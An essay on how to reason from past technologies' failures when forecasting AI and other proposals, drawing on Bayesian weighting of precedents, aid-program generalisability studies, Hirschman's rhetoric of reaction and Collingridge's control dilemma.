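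New technologies have not always caused alarm. American newspapers from the first thirty years of the telephone show hardly any, though the telephone changed daily life a good deal. People also worried too little about some things, such as tobacco and lead in gasoline, and those cases seldom appear on lists of past panics. We can't judge how often alarms are mistaken from a list that includes only mistaken ones.

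People often had both hopes and fears about the same technology. The president of General Electric expected radio to bring perpetual peace, while other people expected it to ruin the young. Protzko and Schooler's *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous* describes fears that radio would crowd out reading and create one mass culture in which nobody disagreed. About a century earlier, people had worried that the young read too many novels. Television's first critics expected it to make everyone conform. According to American Heritage, young people then became so rebellious that many critics blamed television for that instead.

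Both arguments can be right about radio, because promoters and critics alike assumed that it would remake its listeners. If that assumption was wrong, the promised peace and the feared ruin were both unlikely. The arguments conflict only when someone treats a broken promise as proof of harm or a mistaken fear as proof of benefit. Someone who thinks people overrate the effect of new media on character should doubt both the promise that AI will make everyone wiser and the warning that it will make everyone stupid. Neither claim has much to do with whether AI will take people's jobs.

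### Were the fears wrong?

*A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media* treats the alarms over cheap Victorian crime stories, movies and horror comics as mistakes that distracted adults from the real causes of children's troubles. That judgment looks right for the claim that closing movie theaters to children would cure petty theft. But other old fears were accurate. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe who attacked the printing press in the 1470s. He complained, correctly, that it put Ovid's erotic verse within reach of young girls. He also feared that printing would ruin hand copyists, and it largely destroyed their trade. Socrates worried that writing would make people stop using their memories, and few of us now can recite a long poem.

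Critics of past technologies often predicted the change correctly but called it a disaster, and later generations disagreed. Some of that disagreement comes from different values. Filippo de Strata, a monk who condemned the printing press in the 1470s, would be no happier with it today. Some of it depends on who was judging and when. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were right about the harm to their own trade, even though their great-grandchildren were far better off than they had been.

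An alarm can also look mistaken because people acted on it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that President Kennedy expected 15, 20 or 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Treaties, inspections and controls on nuclear materials probably helped limit the spread. Counting Kennedy's forecast as a false alarm therefore treats the success of these precautions as a reason not to take precautions.

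The record of past panics contains errors. Newspapers reported mass hysteria after *The War of the Worlds*, a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and the story became a stock example of radio's power. Freethink says the panic probably never happened, and cites a survey of 5,000 households in which only 2% were listening.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) draws a different conclusion from the same history. Worries recur with each new medium, governments pay for research into them, and the research is often inefficient and ineffective. This is a reason to study new media differently, but weak evidence about whether any particular worry is true. The Transformer essay concludes that opponents of new technologies have seldom stopped them, because the people who gain from cheap cloth or books far outnumber those who lose their trade. The Luddites never had more than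 a few thousand active members, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. The essay acknowledges that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have far more political influence than weavers did, but still expects the backlash to fail. If it does, that won't show that the opponents were wrong about the harm.

*Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) compares forecasters instead of technologies. One group of experts said for over a decade that AI was a bubble or wouldn't get any better, and was wrong. A smaller group made predictions that sounded insane but kept coming true, so Bregman trusts them. This is a sensible use of a track record, and more relevant than comparing AI with coffee or comic books. The record is strongest as evidence of how fast AI will improve, because most of the predictions were about that. A forecaster can be excellent at predicting AI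 progress and still be wrong about whether it will end in catastrophe, for which there is no record yet.

### Four precedents for AI policy

People who want to govern AI choose among precedents too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Others have asked for the openness of the early internet, or for a pause like the one that geneticists once observed. Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, took up precedents that influential people were already citing and added up what each would recommend:

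| Precedent | What happened, in Vermeer's account | AI that it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States agreed on the danger and controlled materials, tests and missiles | Dangerous, expensive, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track |
| The internet | The US government paid for early work, then let engineers and companies set the standards | Low-risk |
| Encryption | The US restricted exports of strong encryption, which hurt its own companies and weakened security, while determined users got it anyway | None; a warning about trying to control software |
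| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused risky experiments, agreed on rules in 1975 and went back to work | Dangerous but easy to build |

The histories of nuclear technology and encryption support opposite conclusions about whether governments should try to restrict dangerous AI. AI resembles both, so asking which it resembles more won't settle the matter. Companies train it on specialized chips, which governments can track somewhat as they track uranium, but the finished model is a file that people can copy as easily as they once copied encryption software. It matters more whether somebody could build a dangerous model on ordinary computers. If they could, Vermeer thinks that controlling the hardware might not work and that heavy-handed rules could do more harm than good. Vermeer would then use the geneticists as the comparison.

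The geneticists' pause worked under conditions that AI lacks. In the early 1970s a small community of researchers agreed on a specific danger, that altered microbes might spread and cause cancer, and they paused their work until they had rules. About 140 people settled those rules at a meeting in Asilomar, California. Forty years later, the debate over editing human embryos involved many more people with a stake in the outcome, and it concerned ethics as well as safety. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, against his own country's regulations. Vermeer points out that the AI industry promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause, as did many of the people who had signed it.

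Even the choice of date can change the lesson. Vermeer counts genetic engineering as having no military side, but only by describing policy as it stood around 1975 and treating biological weapons as a separate subject. The precedent would look much more like the nuclear one if it included today's worries about engineered viruses.

The nuclear precedent also includes several different cases. Some of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed look at weapons, and others at power stations, where regulators learned to make operators prove that their plants were safe. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968. On one account that Hatz reports, the treaty succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Someone who compares AI with the 1946 case will expect a treaty to fail, but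 the 1968 case raises the question of what would give rival governments a shared interest in one.

Researchers disagree about the lesson of wartime secrecy. One found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep research on nuclear fission secret had, at best, limited success. Another cited Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that a company can't count on a long lead over its rivals, and so shouldn't leave safety work until just before it builds a powerful AI. Others thought secrecy itself did harm by making it harder for people to deliberate and for governments to trust one another.

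Many of the 43 works stress how AI differs from nuclear technology and adjust their advice to fit. Chips don't give off radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a finished model for anyone to copy. For reasons like these, most of the works that consider an IAEA for AI warn against copying the agency directly. But Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review can't show how many researchers considered the nuclear comparison and chose a different one.

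## How far earlier failures should change a forecast

Suppose the town council gives the online assemblies an even chance of disappointing. Then an opponent brings up the cable channel, and the council agrees that it failed. The council should now raise its estimate of the chance that the assemblies will disappoint. The transport formula could be used to calculate the increase if somebody knew which condition mattered and how common it was. Usually nobody does, so a cruder calculation is needed. Its numbers are illustrative, except where a study measured them.

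### One failure

Let q be the chance that the proposal falls short, as the council judged it before hearing about the precedent, and suppose the precedent had the same initial chance of falling short. Let w be the chance that one shared cause settles both outcomes, so that both fall short or neither does. Otherwise, with probability 1 − w, the outcomes are independent.

Both can fall short in two ways. The shared cause brings them down together with probability wq, or they fail separately with probability (1 − w)q². Dividing the sum by q, the chance that the precedent fell short, gives the forecast for someone who knows that it did:

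P(proposal falls short | precedent fell short) = w + (1 − w)q

The vertical bar means "given that." If the precedent had succeeded, the forecast would be (1 − w)q, because a shared cause would have made the proposal succeed too.

| q | w | Forecast if the precedent fell short | Forecast if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
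| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

In every row the two forecasts differ by exactly w. People can therefore find the w they are assuming by asking what they would have forecast if the precedent had gone well. Someone who forecasts 80% now and would have forecast 20% in that case is assuming a w of 0.6. Someone who would be just as pessimistic about AI if social media had turned out well is assuming a w of zero, and could drop social media from the argument without weakening it.

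*The Outside View isn’t magic* applies a similar test to theories that put the farming revolution, the industrial revolution and future technology on a single trend. It argues that discovering a trove of documents about the industrial revolution wouldn't change anyone's view of future technology, though one reader replied that a large enough trove might.

The formula also avoids a problem raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the Bayesian account of evidence, a fact supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was on background knowledge alone. Analogies fit this account badly, partly because it is hard to state everything in an analogy as a single fact. In the formula, the fact is only that the precedent fell short, and the rest of the analogy is included in w.

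Nearly everyone knows how social media turned out, so a person's present forecast for AI probably takes that into account. Using that forecast as q and then applying the formula would count social media twice.

### When almost everything falls short

With q at 0.9, the failed precedent raises the forecast from 90% to 91% if w is 0.1 and to 96% if w is 0.6. The forecast was already alarming without it. If nine technologies in ten fall short of their ideals, one more failure is weak evidence about the next one. It also doesn't help distinguish good proposals from bad ones, because a critic could make the same argument against all of them. A success would be much stronger evidence, cutting the forecast from 90% to 36% when w is 0.6.

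Almost nothing fulfils a promise as grand as perpetual peace, so the telegraph's failure to bring it hardly changes what anyone should expect of radio. *The Outside View isn’t magic* argues that past cases carry over best when they show a human bias, since people are much the same each time. Its example is doctors, who for most of history were educated, confident and useless. That bias is a good reason to discount what promoters promise, but it doesn't help a council choose between two proposals whose promoters both exaggerate.

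A critic can make a stronger case by naming a rarer kind of failure. Suppose that nine technologies in ten fall short of their promises but only three in ten leave their users worse off. If the precedent left its users worse off, and the weight w given to it is 0.3, the chance that the proposal will do the same rises from 30% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. The critic has to prove more about the precedent, but doing so gives listeners much more reason to care.

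### Picking the example

So far the precedent has come from nowhere, as though the council had drawn it from a hat. In a debate, somebody picks it. Suppose that ten past technologies would each make a passable comparison, and that each had an independent 30% chance of falling short. The chance that at least one did is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

A critic who wants a failure can find one 97% of the time, even though most of these technologies succeeded.

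The likelihood ratio shows how little that is worth. It is the probability of the evidence if the proposal will fall short, divided by its probability if it won't. Say that technologies like this one fall short half the time if the proposal is going to, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The critic can then name a failure with probability 0.999 in the first situation and 0.972 in the second, so the ratio is 1.03. Other things that a listener might learn about the same ten cases are worth more:

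| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten fell short | 1.03 | 51% |
| One case, drawn at random, fell short | 1.67 | 63% |
| Exactly five of the ten fell short | 2.39 | 71% |
| Exactly three of the ten fell short | 0.44 | 31% |

As the last row shows, a critic can truthfully name three failures and leave out seven successes, even though the ten cases together favor the proposal. This is a good reason to have experts list every similar case first, as the structured analogies method does.

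Selection can distort a record just as badly in the other direction. Collins's *Generalisability* describes a comparison of "nudges," small changes in how officials present a choice. In academic journals, the average nudge increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two American nudge units, the average was 1.4 points, so a forecast based on the journal average would have been about six times too high. Journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small trials, explained about 70% of the gap.

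### Several failures

Critics usually cite more than one example. Suppose they cite five precedents that all failed, and that nobody chose those precedents because they failed. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the failure rate can treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After k failures in n cases, the chance that the next case fails is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), so five failures in five cases give 6/7, or about 86%. One failure in one case gives 2/3, the same as the earlier formula with q = 0.5 and w = 1/3.

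The rule assumes that the five cases are separate pieces of evidence. They may not be. The Radio Corporation of America promoted both radio and television in the United States, and advertisers paid for both, so their disappointments could be one disappointment counted twice. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth. With n cases, and a correlation of r between any two of them, it is

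n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five cases correlated at 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent cases. Putting 1.7 failures out of 1.7 into the rule gives a failure probability of about 0.73 instead of 0.86.

This correction is rough. The formula measures how uncertain an average is, and entering a fraction of a case into the other rule is a shortcut. Nobody has measured the 0.5 correlation either. At that value, even a thousand failures would count as fewer than two cases and the forecast could never pass 75%, which seems to give repeated failures too little weight.

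A high w makes a precedent more informative because the precedent is correlated with the proposal, while a high r makes a set of precedents less informative because they are correlated with each other. If advertising spoiled all five precedents and will also pay for the proposal, the five failures point to one cause that applies to the proposal, and w should be high. If users will pay for the proposal instead, the five failures are effectively one piece of evidence about advertising.

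### How well one trial predicts another

For some questions, w is close to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cartwright's view that one careful experiment can be enough for a chemical compound with a stable nature. Nobody has measured w for whole technologies, but economists have measured something similar for aid programs that governments and charities have tried repeatedly in different places.

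The economist Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of program, including school meals, bed nets and microcredit. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that results varied widely, and that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. Collins reports that in the published version, for the median pairing of program and outcome, one study's result correctly predicted 61% of the time whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect. A simple prediction of the size of the effect was likely to be wrong by about 249%.

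In slides from a 2019 talk, Vivalt puts the first figure at 67%, but predictability varied widely by program. The direction of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for only a few pairings, such as bed nets and malaria, or cash payments to parents and school enrollment. For microcredit and financial literacy classes, it was predictable only slightly more than half the time.

These figures allow a rough guess at w. If programs helped and harmed equally often, two unrelated results would agree in direction half the time, and 61% agreement would imply a w of 0.22. But most programs probably do some good. If 70% do, unrelated results would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and 61% agreement would imply a w of about 0.07. Agreement of 67% would imply a w of 0.34 under the first assumption and 0.21 under the second. So for two trials of the same kind of program, w is probably between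 0.1 and 0.3.

Social media and AI are much less alike than two school meal programs, so using a w of 0.6 for them requires a special argument, such as a well-supported cause of the earlier failure. Such an argument may exist, because a large failure with an obvious cause may carry over better than a very small effect, which can change from a gain to a loss with a small change in how people run the program.

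Larger trials would not help much. Vivalt used a standard model in which each study's result is

Y = θ̄ + η + ε,

where θ̄ is the average effect of that kind of program, η is how far the true effect in this place differs from the average, and ε is the luck of who was in the sample. Luck accounted for only 9% of the variation between results. Most of the rest reflects real differences between one trial and another.

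A well-established average can be a poor forecast. Suppose that 64 trials show a program raising school attendance by 3 points on average, and that true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 2 to 4 points, but the effect at the next school could easily fall anywhere from −5 to 11 points, and there is a 23% chance that the program will lower attendance there. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) calls the wider range a prediction interval, and recommends it because the confidence interval does not show how much true effects differ.

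Knowing more about each study helps, though not always by much. When Vivalt picked the single characteristic that best explained the differences between studies, the unexplained variation fell by two thirds for the effect of deworming on children's weight, but by only a fifth for the effect of cash payments on enrollment. Location was surprisingly unhelpful. In a comment on a forum post about her findings, she wrote that a result from Kenya doesn't generalize very well even to Kenya, and that she suspected small details of delivery often matter more than the setting.

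Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster disagree with this whole approach. In *The Generalizability Puzzle*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, they argue that asking how many times a study needs repeating is the wrong question, and that decision makers should look at mechanisms, meaning how a program produces its effect. In the terms used here, they think a forecaster who understands the mechanism can find the cases where w is high. Vivalt would welcome any model that predicts better, but doubts that mechanisms will fully solve the problem.

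### Better evidence from closer to home

*Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions* (Orr, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) tested forecasts using three large American trials, of charter schools, classroom technology and the preschool program Head Start. The researchers left out one site at a time, predicted its result from the other sites, and compared the prediction with the actual result. They found the errors large enough to be "cause for concern," and think errors in real forecasts would be larger, partly because the sites in each trial all ran at about the same time. A real forecast also has to account for change over time, and one based on a past technology often has to account for decades of it.

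Another test matters more for deciding what evidence to collect. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) compares two ways to predict how much more children learn in private schools than in public ones. The first applies rigorous results from elsewhere to every country. The second uses each country's own figures, which are biased because families who choose private schools differ from those who don't. Under assumptions Pritchett considers plausible, the first method's typical error was three times larger, because the true effect varied so much between countries.

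*What to Do When the Evidence Wasn't Made for Your Country* (Brien, 2026) describes an even better method, which starts from the local figures and subtracts the amount by which such figures usually overstate the benefit. In all three published comparisons, which cover private schools, migrants' wages and microcredit, this method did better than using the international average. Pritchett wrote or co-wrote the papers behind all three, so independent tests would be useful.

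For the town, this suggests running a small pilot. Suppose 80% of the volunteers in a trial assembly keep attending. They probably like politics more than their neighbors do. If volunteers in other towns' pilots overstated later attendance by 25 points, the council should expect about 55%, and that figure is likely to be more useful than anything it could learn from cable television. Brien accepts that the average from elsewhere is still the right starting point for something truly new, with no local record. The council should therefore rely on precedents most at the beginning and less as it learns about the assemblies themselves.

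### Are the numbers a pretense?

Many readers will object that nobody knows w for social media and AI, and that writing 0.6 makes a hunch look more precise than it is. Vivalt has some sympathy with this objection. When an interviewer pressed her for a single number summarizing how far results carry over, she declined, and later explained that the amount of unexplained variation depends on the model.

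People who refuse to write down w, the weight they give an earlier failure, still assume a value for it. Suppose a critic first gave AI an even chance of disappointing and now, because of social media, puts that chance at 90%. Solving w + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.9 gives a w of 0.8, far above what two trials of the same aid program usually support. Calculating w shows that the critic should be able to explain why social media and AI are so much more closely linked than those two trials.

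The forecast can also be a range. If q lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.1 and 0.3, the forecast lies between 46% and 72%. The claim that the proposal will probably fail holds over most of that range, but not below 50%. In 1983 the economist Ed Leamer, whom Pritchett cites, complained that economists published results without showing how easily a change of assumptions could overturn them. He called this sensitivity to assumptions "fragility."

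Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) turn this idea into a method in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. Their simplest example can be adapted to technology. Suppose one past service had neither advertising nor lock-in, another had both, and the second did 1.2 units more harm. A new service will have advertising but no lock-in. The two precedents show the combined effect of the features, but not how much of it is due to advertising. If we assume that adding either feature changes the harm by at most 1 unit, advertising must add between 0.2 and 1 unit. A narrower range requires a further assumption, which the forecaster should state.

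The method was then tested on seven microcredit experiments, with each country's result predicted from the other six. Nine terms described the lending conditions, such as interest rates and loan sizes, but six countries supply only five independent comparisons, so the data could not determine all nine effects. For Bosnia, 46% of the gap between its conditions and the average of the other six lay in directions on which those six provided no evidence. For Morocco, it was 89%. The method therefore gave some support to a forecast for Bosnia but too little to justify one for Morocco. The actual effects on household revenue were almost the same, 79.8 units in Bosnia and 80.9 in Morocco, so using one country's result as the forecast for the other would have been accurate, but only by luck.

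## From an expected shortfall to a decision on the proposal

Suppose a sound forecast has convinced everyone on the town council that the online assemblies will probably not revive local democracy. That alone doesn't justify rejecting them, because the council would then keep its planning hearings, which haven't revived local democracy either. An opponent of the assemblies still has to show that the hearings, or something else the town could realistically do, would serve residents better.

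### Real alternatives

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz named this mistake the nirvana approach. People who take it look for gaps between a real arrangement and an ideal one, and conclude from any they find that the real arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other, as he explained in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was accusing a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow, of this mistake.

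Demsetz's criticism applied to people who wanted change. For example, an economist sees that markets produce too much pollution and designs a tax that would fix this on paper, but forgets that self-interested legislators will write the tax and self-interested regulators will run it. The opponent of the assemblies makes the same mistake in arguing against change, by comparing the assemblies' likely results with a revived democracy that nobody is offering.

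The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with Demsetz's warning that this way of thinking invites three fallacies: "the grass is always greener," "the free lunch" and "people could be different." A supporter of the assemblies could commit the first by arguing that they must be better because the planning hearings are dull, the second by ignoring the staff needed to run them, and the third by assuming that residents who have never opened a council paper will read forty pages before each session.

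Demsetz did allow comparisons with an ideal, provided every option is measured against the same one. Suppose the ideal is worth 100, the assemblies would deliver 30 and the hearings deliver 12. The gaps are 70 and 88, so the assemblies win, as they would if the council compared 30 with 12 directly. Shortfalls can mislead when each option is measured against its own ideal. A new noticeboard whose ideal is worth 2 and which delivers 2 has no shortfall, but that is no reason to prefer it to assemblies that would deliver 30.

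The choice of comparison matters a great deal for nuclear power. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Parson puts the deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident at about 35 soon afterward, plus about 4,000 early deaths from cancer on a United Nations estimate. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Parson imagines the United States replacing all its coal plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators. Even with three accidents like Chernobyl every year, about a thousand fewer people would die annually. With an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths, three accidents a year would be much worse than coal, though one would still be better. Counting deaths also leaves out the homes that people had to abandon. Still, anyone who cites Chernobyl as a reason to close reactors should say what will generate the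 electricity instead.

### How big a failure, and what kind

Suppose a proposal's supporters promise 100 units of benefit at a cost of 20, but the best forecast of the benefit is 30. That is 70 less than promised, but the net benefit is still 30 − 20 = 10. People should accept the proposal unless spending the same 20 elsewhere would bring a larger benefit.

Now add a 10% chance that it also causes a separate loss of 150:

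30 − 20 − 0.1 × 150 = −5.

The proposal still delivers 30 of the promised 100, but people should now turn it down. Rejecting it becomes the better choice once the chance of the loss exceeds 10/150, or about 6.7%. At a 5% chance, the proposal is still worth 2.5.

An opponent who cites a failed precedent should therefore consider which number it bears on. A cable channel that few people watched is evidence about the benefit of 30, which would have to drop below 20 before the shortfall alone could justify rejecting the proposal. An online forum that leaked residents' private complaints would be evidence about the 10% chance of serious harm, where a change of a few percentage points would decide the matter. Most arguments from disappointing technologies are about the benefit, but the chance of serious harm often matters more.

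This sum adds everyone's gains and losses together. If a few residents would bear the whole loss of 150, the council could reasonably refuse even a proposal with a slightly positive total.

### Backfire, futility and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted the predictions of failure that people make about reforms. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that became part of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), surveyed conservative attacks on the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state. He found the same three arguments over and over. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will push society in the opposite direction from the one intended. The futility thesis holds that it will leave everything important as it was. The jeopardy thesis holds that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Each calls for a different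 kind of precedent:

| Argument against the proposal | Precedent that would support it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It will backfire (perversity) | One that left its own goal further away | The outcome that promoters aimed at, worse than in the counterfactual |
| It will change nothing (futility) | One that people used widely to no effect | Several outcomes, all about the same as in the counterfactual, after time for people to adapt |
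| It will endanger past gains (jeopardy) | One that damaged something else people valued | A loss outside the promoters' aims, and a causal link to the technology |

Hirschman insisted that calling a change perverse is a much stronger claim than saying it falls short or has side effects. He thought that side effects usually cancel only part of a benefit. Seatbelts may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of deaths. Similarly, Parson reports that people with more efficient cars drive more, which cancels at most a third of the fuel saving.

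Some precedents for backfire rest mostly on reputation. In 1936 Colombia passed a land law meant to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, it did the reverse, because landowners evicted tenants before the law could help them. Both conservatives and radicals repeated this story. Hirschman examined the historical record and became certain that critics had maligned the law, which had several useful results.

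Perverse effects do happen. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) describes an argument about American employers who enrolled workers in pension plans automatically. More workers joined, but the plans often set contributions at 3% of pay, less than many would have chosen, so total savings could fall. This is a good precedent for anyone designing another default, because it concerns the savings the employers wanted to increase and explains how they could fall.

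The Bangladesh nutrition project barely affected malnutrition, so it is a fair precedent for futility. Household appliances also look futile if judged only by housewives' hours, which had fallen little by 1965, but they are a poor precedent because families had far cleaner clothes. A past technology is good evidence of futility only if a second and third measure also show little benefit.

Jeopardy arguments are the hardest to judge because the gain and the loss are often different in kind. Sanders and Schneier's claim that social media endangers democracy is a jeopardy argument. In the town, such an argument might be that the council will stop letting residents speak at its meetings once the assemblies exist. Another town where that happened would be a relevant precedent, but cable television would not.

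Hirschman did not try to refute the arguments he collected, and two hundred years of repetition does not make them false. He did give a reason to expect backfire to be rare, which is that governments mostly make policy in small, repeated steps, so they notice and correct perverse effects. That reasoning is persuasive for seatbelt rules but less so for a technology that hundreds of millions of people take up in a few years. Sunstein concludes that the three arguments sometimes have evidence behind them but are often speculation, and he wants researchers to test them case by case.

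Acting on a forecast of backfire carries risks too. Critics of England's Poor Laws said that relief created more poverty by rewarding idleness. In 1834 Parliament made the workhouse the only form of relief and made it harsh enough to deter applicants. Protests and riots followed, and Dickens criticized the workhouses in *Oliver Twist*. Hirschman thinks the experience discredited the argument about idleness for a long time. Anyone who cites the old Poor Laws as a precedent against welfare should also discuss what replaced them.

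### The reformers' stock replies

Defenders of change have stock arguments of their own, as Hirschman admitted in an article for The American Prospect. When warned that a reform will backfire, they say that disaster is coming unless we act at once. When told that it will change nothing, they say that history is moving their way and resistance is pointless. When others fear that it will endanger past gains, they say that the new reform and the old ones will strengthen each other.

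All three let a defender avoid discussing the precedent. The prediction in a Transformer essay that the backlash against AI will fail may well be right, but a defender who offered it as a reason to welcome AI would be using the argument from history. Resilience Alliance's *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction* quotes Hirschman's observation that people can always answer the dangers of action with the dangers of inaction. Someone therefore has to estimate both dangers.

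Hirschman advised reformers to give up the appeals to disaster and to history, to go easy on the claim that all good things go together, and to look for the drawbacks of their own proposals. But he also thought they could overdo the search. When Americans were debating whether to take child support directly out of absent fathers' wages, participants received a memorandum warning that men might take jobs off the books, move to another state under a new name, or press women to have abortions. Hirschman commented that imagining a reaction is very weak evidence of how common it will be. An opponent who can cite a precedent in which fathers did these things has a much stronger case than one who can only list them as possibilities.

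### Reject, redesign, try it out or regulate

Once the council knows what kind of failure to expect, it can do more than approve or reject the proposal. A precedent can support at least four responses, and each requires the precedent to show something different.

Rejecting the proposal requires the most justification. The council needs reason to expect that a cause it can't remove will make the result worse than the real alternatives, or that the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. Redesign requires a known cause of the shortfall that somebody can remove. Sanders and Schneier make this argument for redesign in the case of AI. If the cable channel failed because the council ignored what people said on it, the council could bind itself to debate and vote on every assembly recommendation within three months. The risk, as with California's smaller classes,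 is that another necessary condition is also missing.

If nobody knows why cable failed, a reversible trial is the better response, because it could show whether the assemblies have the same problem. Early regulation suits harms that become visible only once they are hard to escape. The council can also combine these responses by trying a redesigned assembly under temporary rules.

The choice between a trial and early rules depends largely on timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used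 cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Later everyone could see the pollution, but by then whole societies depended on cars.

### When a trial is worth running

The earlier sum shows what this means for a trial. With its 10% chance of losing 150, the proposal was worth −5. Suppose a trial costs 3 and always reveals whether the loss is coming, in time to stop. Nine times in ten the council goes ahead and gains 10, and otherwise it stops and gains nothing:

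0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6.

The trial has turned a bad proposal into a good one. If it catches the danger only half the time, there is a 5% chance that the council goes ahead and ends up with 10 − 150 = −140:

0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 140 − 3 = −1.

The council would now do better to drop the whole idea. In this example, the trial has to detect the danger at least 57% of the time to be worth running. A pilot assembly should quickly reveal whether members stop attending. But a trial of Facebook on two hundred people could hardly have shown how it would affect an election, because any such effect depends on millions of users sharing posts.

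Even a well-designed trial becomes a commitment if nobody can undo it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society and sets sixteen conditions for doing it responsibly. These include first learning what one can by other means, expanding gradually, watching for harm, being willing to stop, avoiding lock-in, and being able to reverse any harm or, if that isn't possible, compensate for it. For the town, this might mean a six-month trial in one neighborhood while the planning hearings continue. If the council cancels the hearings and sells the hall on the first day, it has made its decision before seeing the trial's results.

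Some changes don't allow a trial of this kind. Once a company releases a finished AI model for anyone to copy, it can't recall the copies. The company could test the model beforehand, but it would have to rely on forecasts and any available precedents to decide whether to release it.

Collingridge's own advice was to favor decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody has early on. If ignorance were complete, Croy argues, we might as well choose at random. In most cases ignorance is only partial, so Croy recommends only that the options under development always include some that are easy to correct. When a problem is urgent, such as finding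 a treatment for AIDS, a less flexible option may be the reasonable choice.

Precedents can supply part of what Croy says is missing. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that knowing about a class of similar decisions may let people avoid big mistakes, even before anyone has used the technology in question. The history of social media can't show what AI will do to society, but it suggests which mistakes are hard to undo. One of these, on Sanders and Schneier's account, was letting companies lock users in. Requiring portable data while people can still leave is then a fairly easy way to keep options open.

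### Early rules that can change

Parson checked Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of regulation and found it real but less severe than it sounds. Governments controlled new technologies fairly well when the harm happened in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of factory may release a pollutant that chemists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait to learn what it does. Governments also did well when they were dealing with a few expert operators who had strong safety habits, as in civil aviation, or with scientists whose funders could make them stop.

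Predictions of harm were less successful when the mechanism was new. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Harms that depend on how people behave, such as the effects of smartphones on teenagers, are also hard to predict, as are the harms of vaguely defined technologies, among which Parson counts AI. Once a precedent has revealed a mechanism, people may find it easier to predict the harms of the next technology that works the same way.

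For cases where waiting would be dangerous, Parson proposes early rules that regulators can tighten, loosen or redraw as they learn. He concedes that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical experts and make it harder to hold regulators accountable. Loosening deserves as much attention as tightening, because a rule can become entrenched just as a technology can. The law against online sex trafficking that ITIF cites is a reason to plan for rules that fail.

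### When people agreed because of the promise

These calculations give the ideal no weight of its own. One might object that it should count when it was the reason people agreed to a change. Politicians depend on promises of such ideals. *The exhausted futures of neoliberalism* (Beckert, 2020) uses the term "promissory legitimacy" for the support that political authority can gain from credible promises about the future.

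Suppose the council promised residents a benefit worth 100, they voted to spend 20, and they got a benefit worth 30. They are 10 better off, so it isn't obvious what they have lost. They might have voted the same way on an honest forecast of 30. Or they might have spent the money on the library, which would have been worth 35, in which case the promise left them 5 worse off. But comparing the assemblies with the library already accounts for that 5. If the broken promise matters in itself, it must matter for some reason besides the lost benefit.

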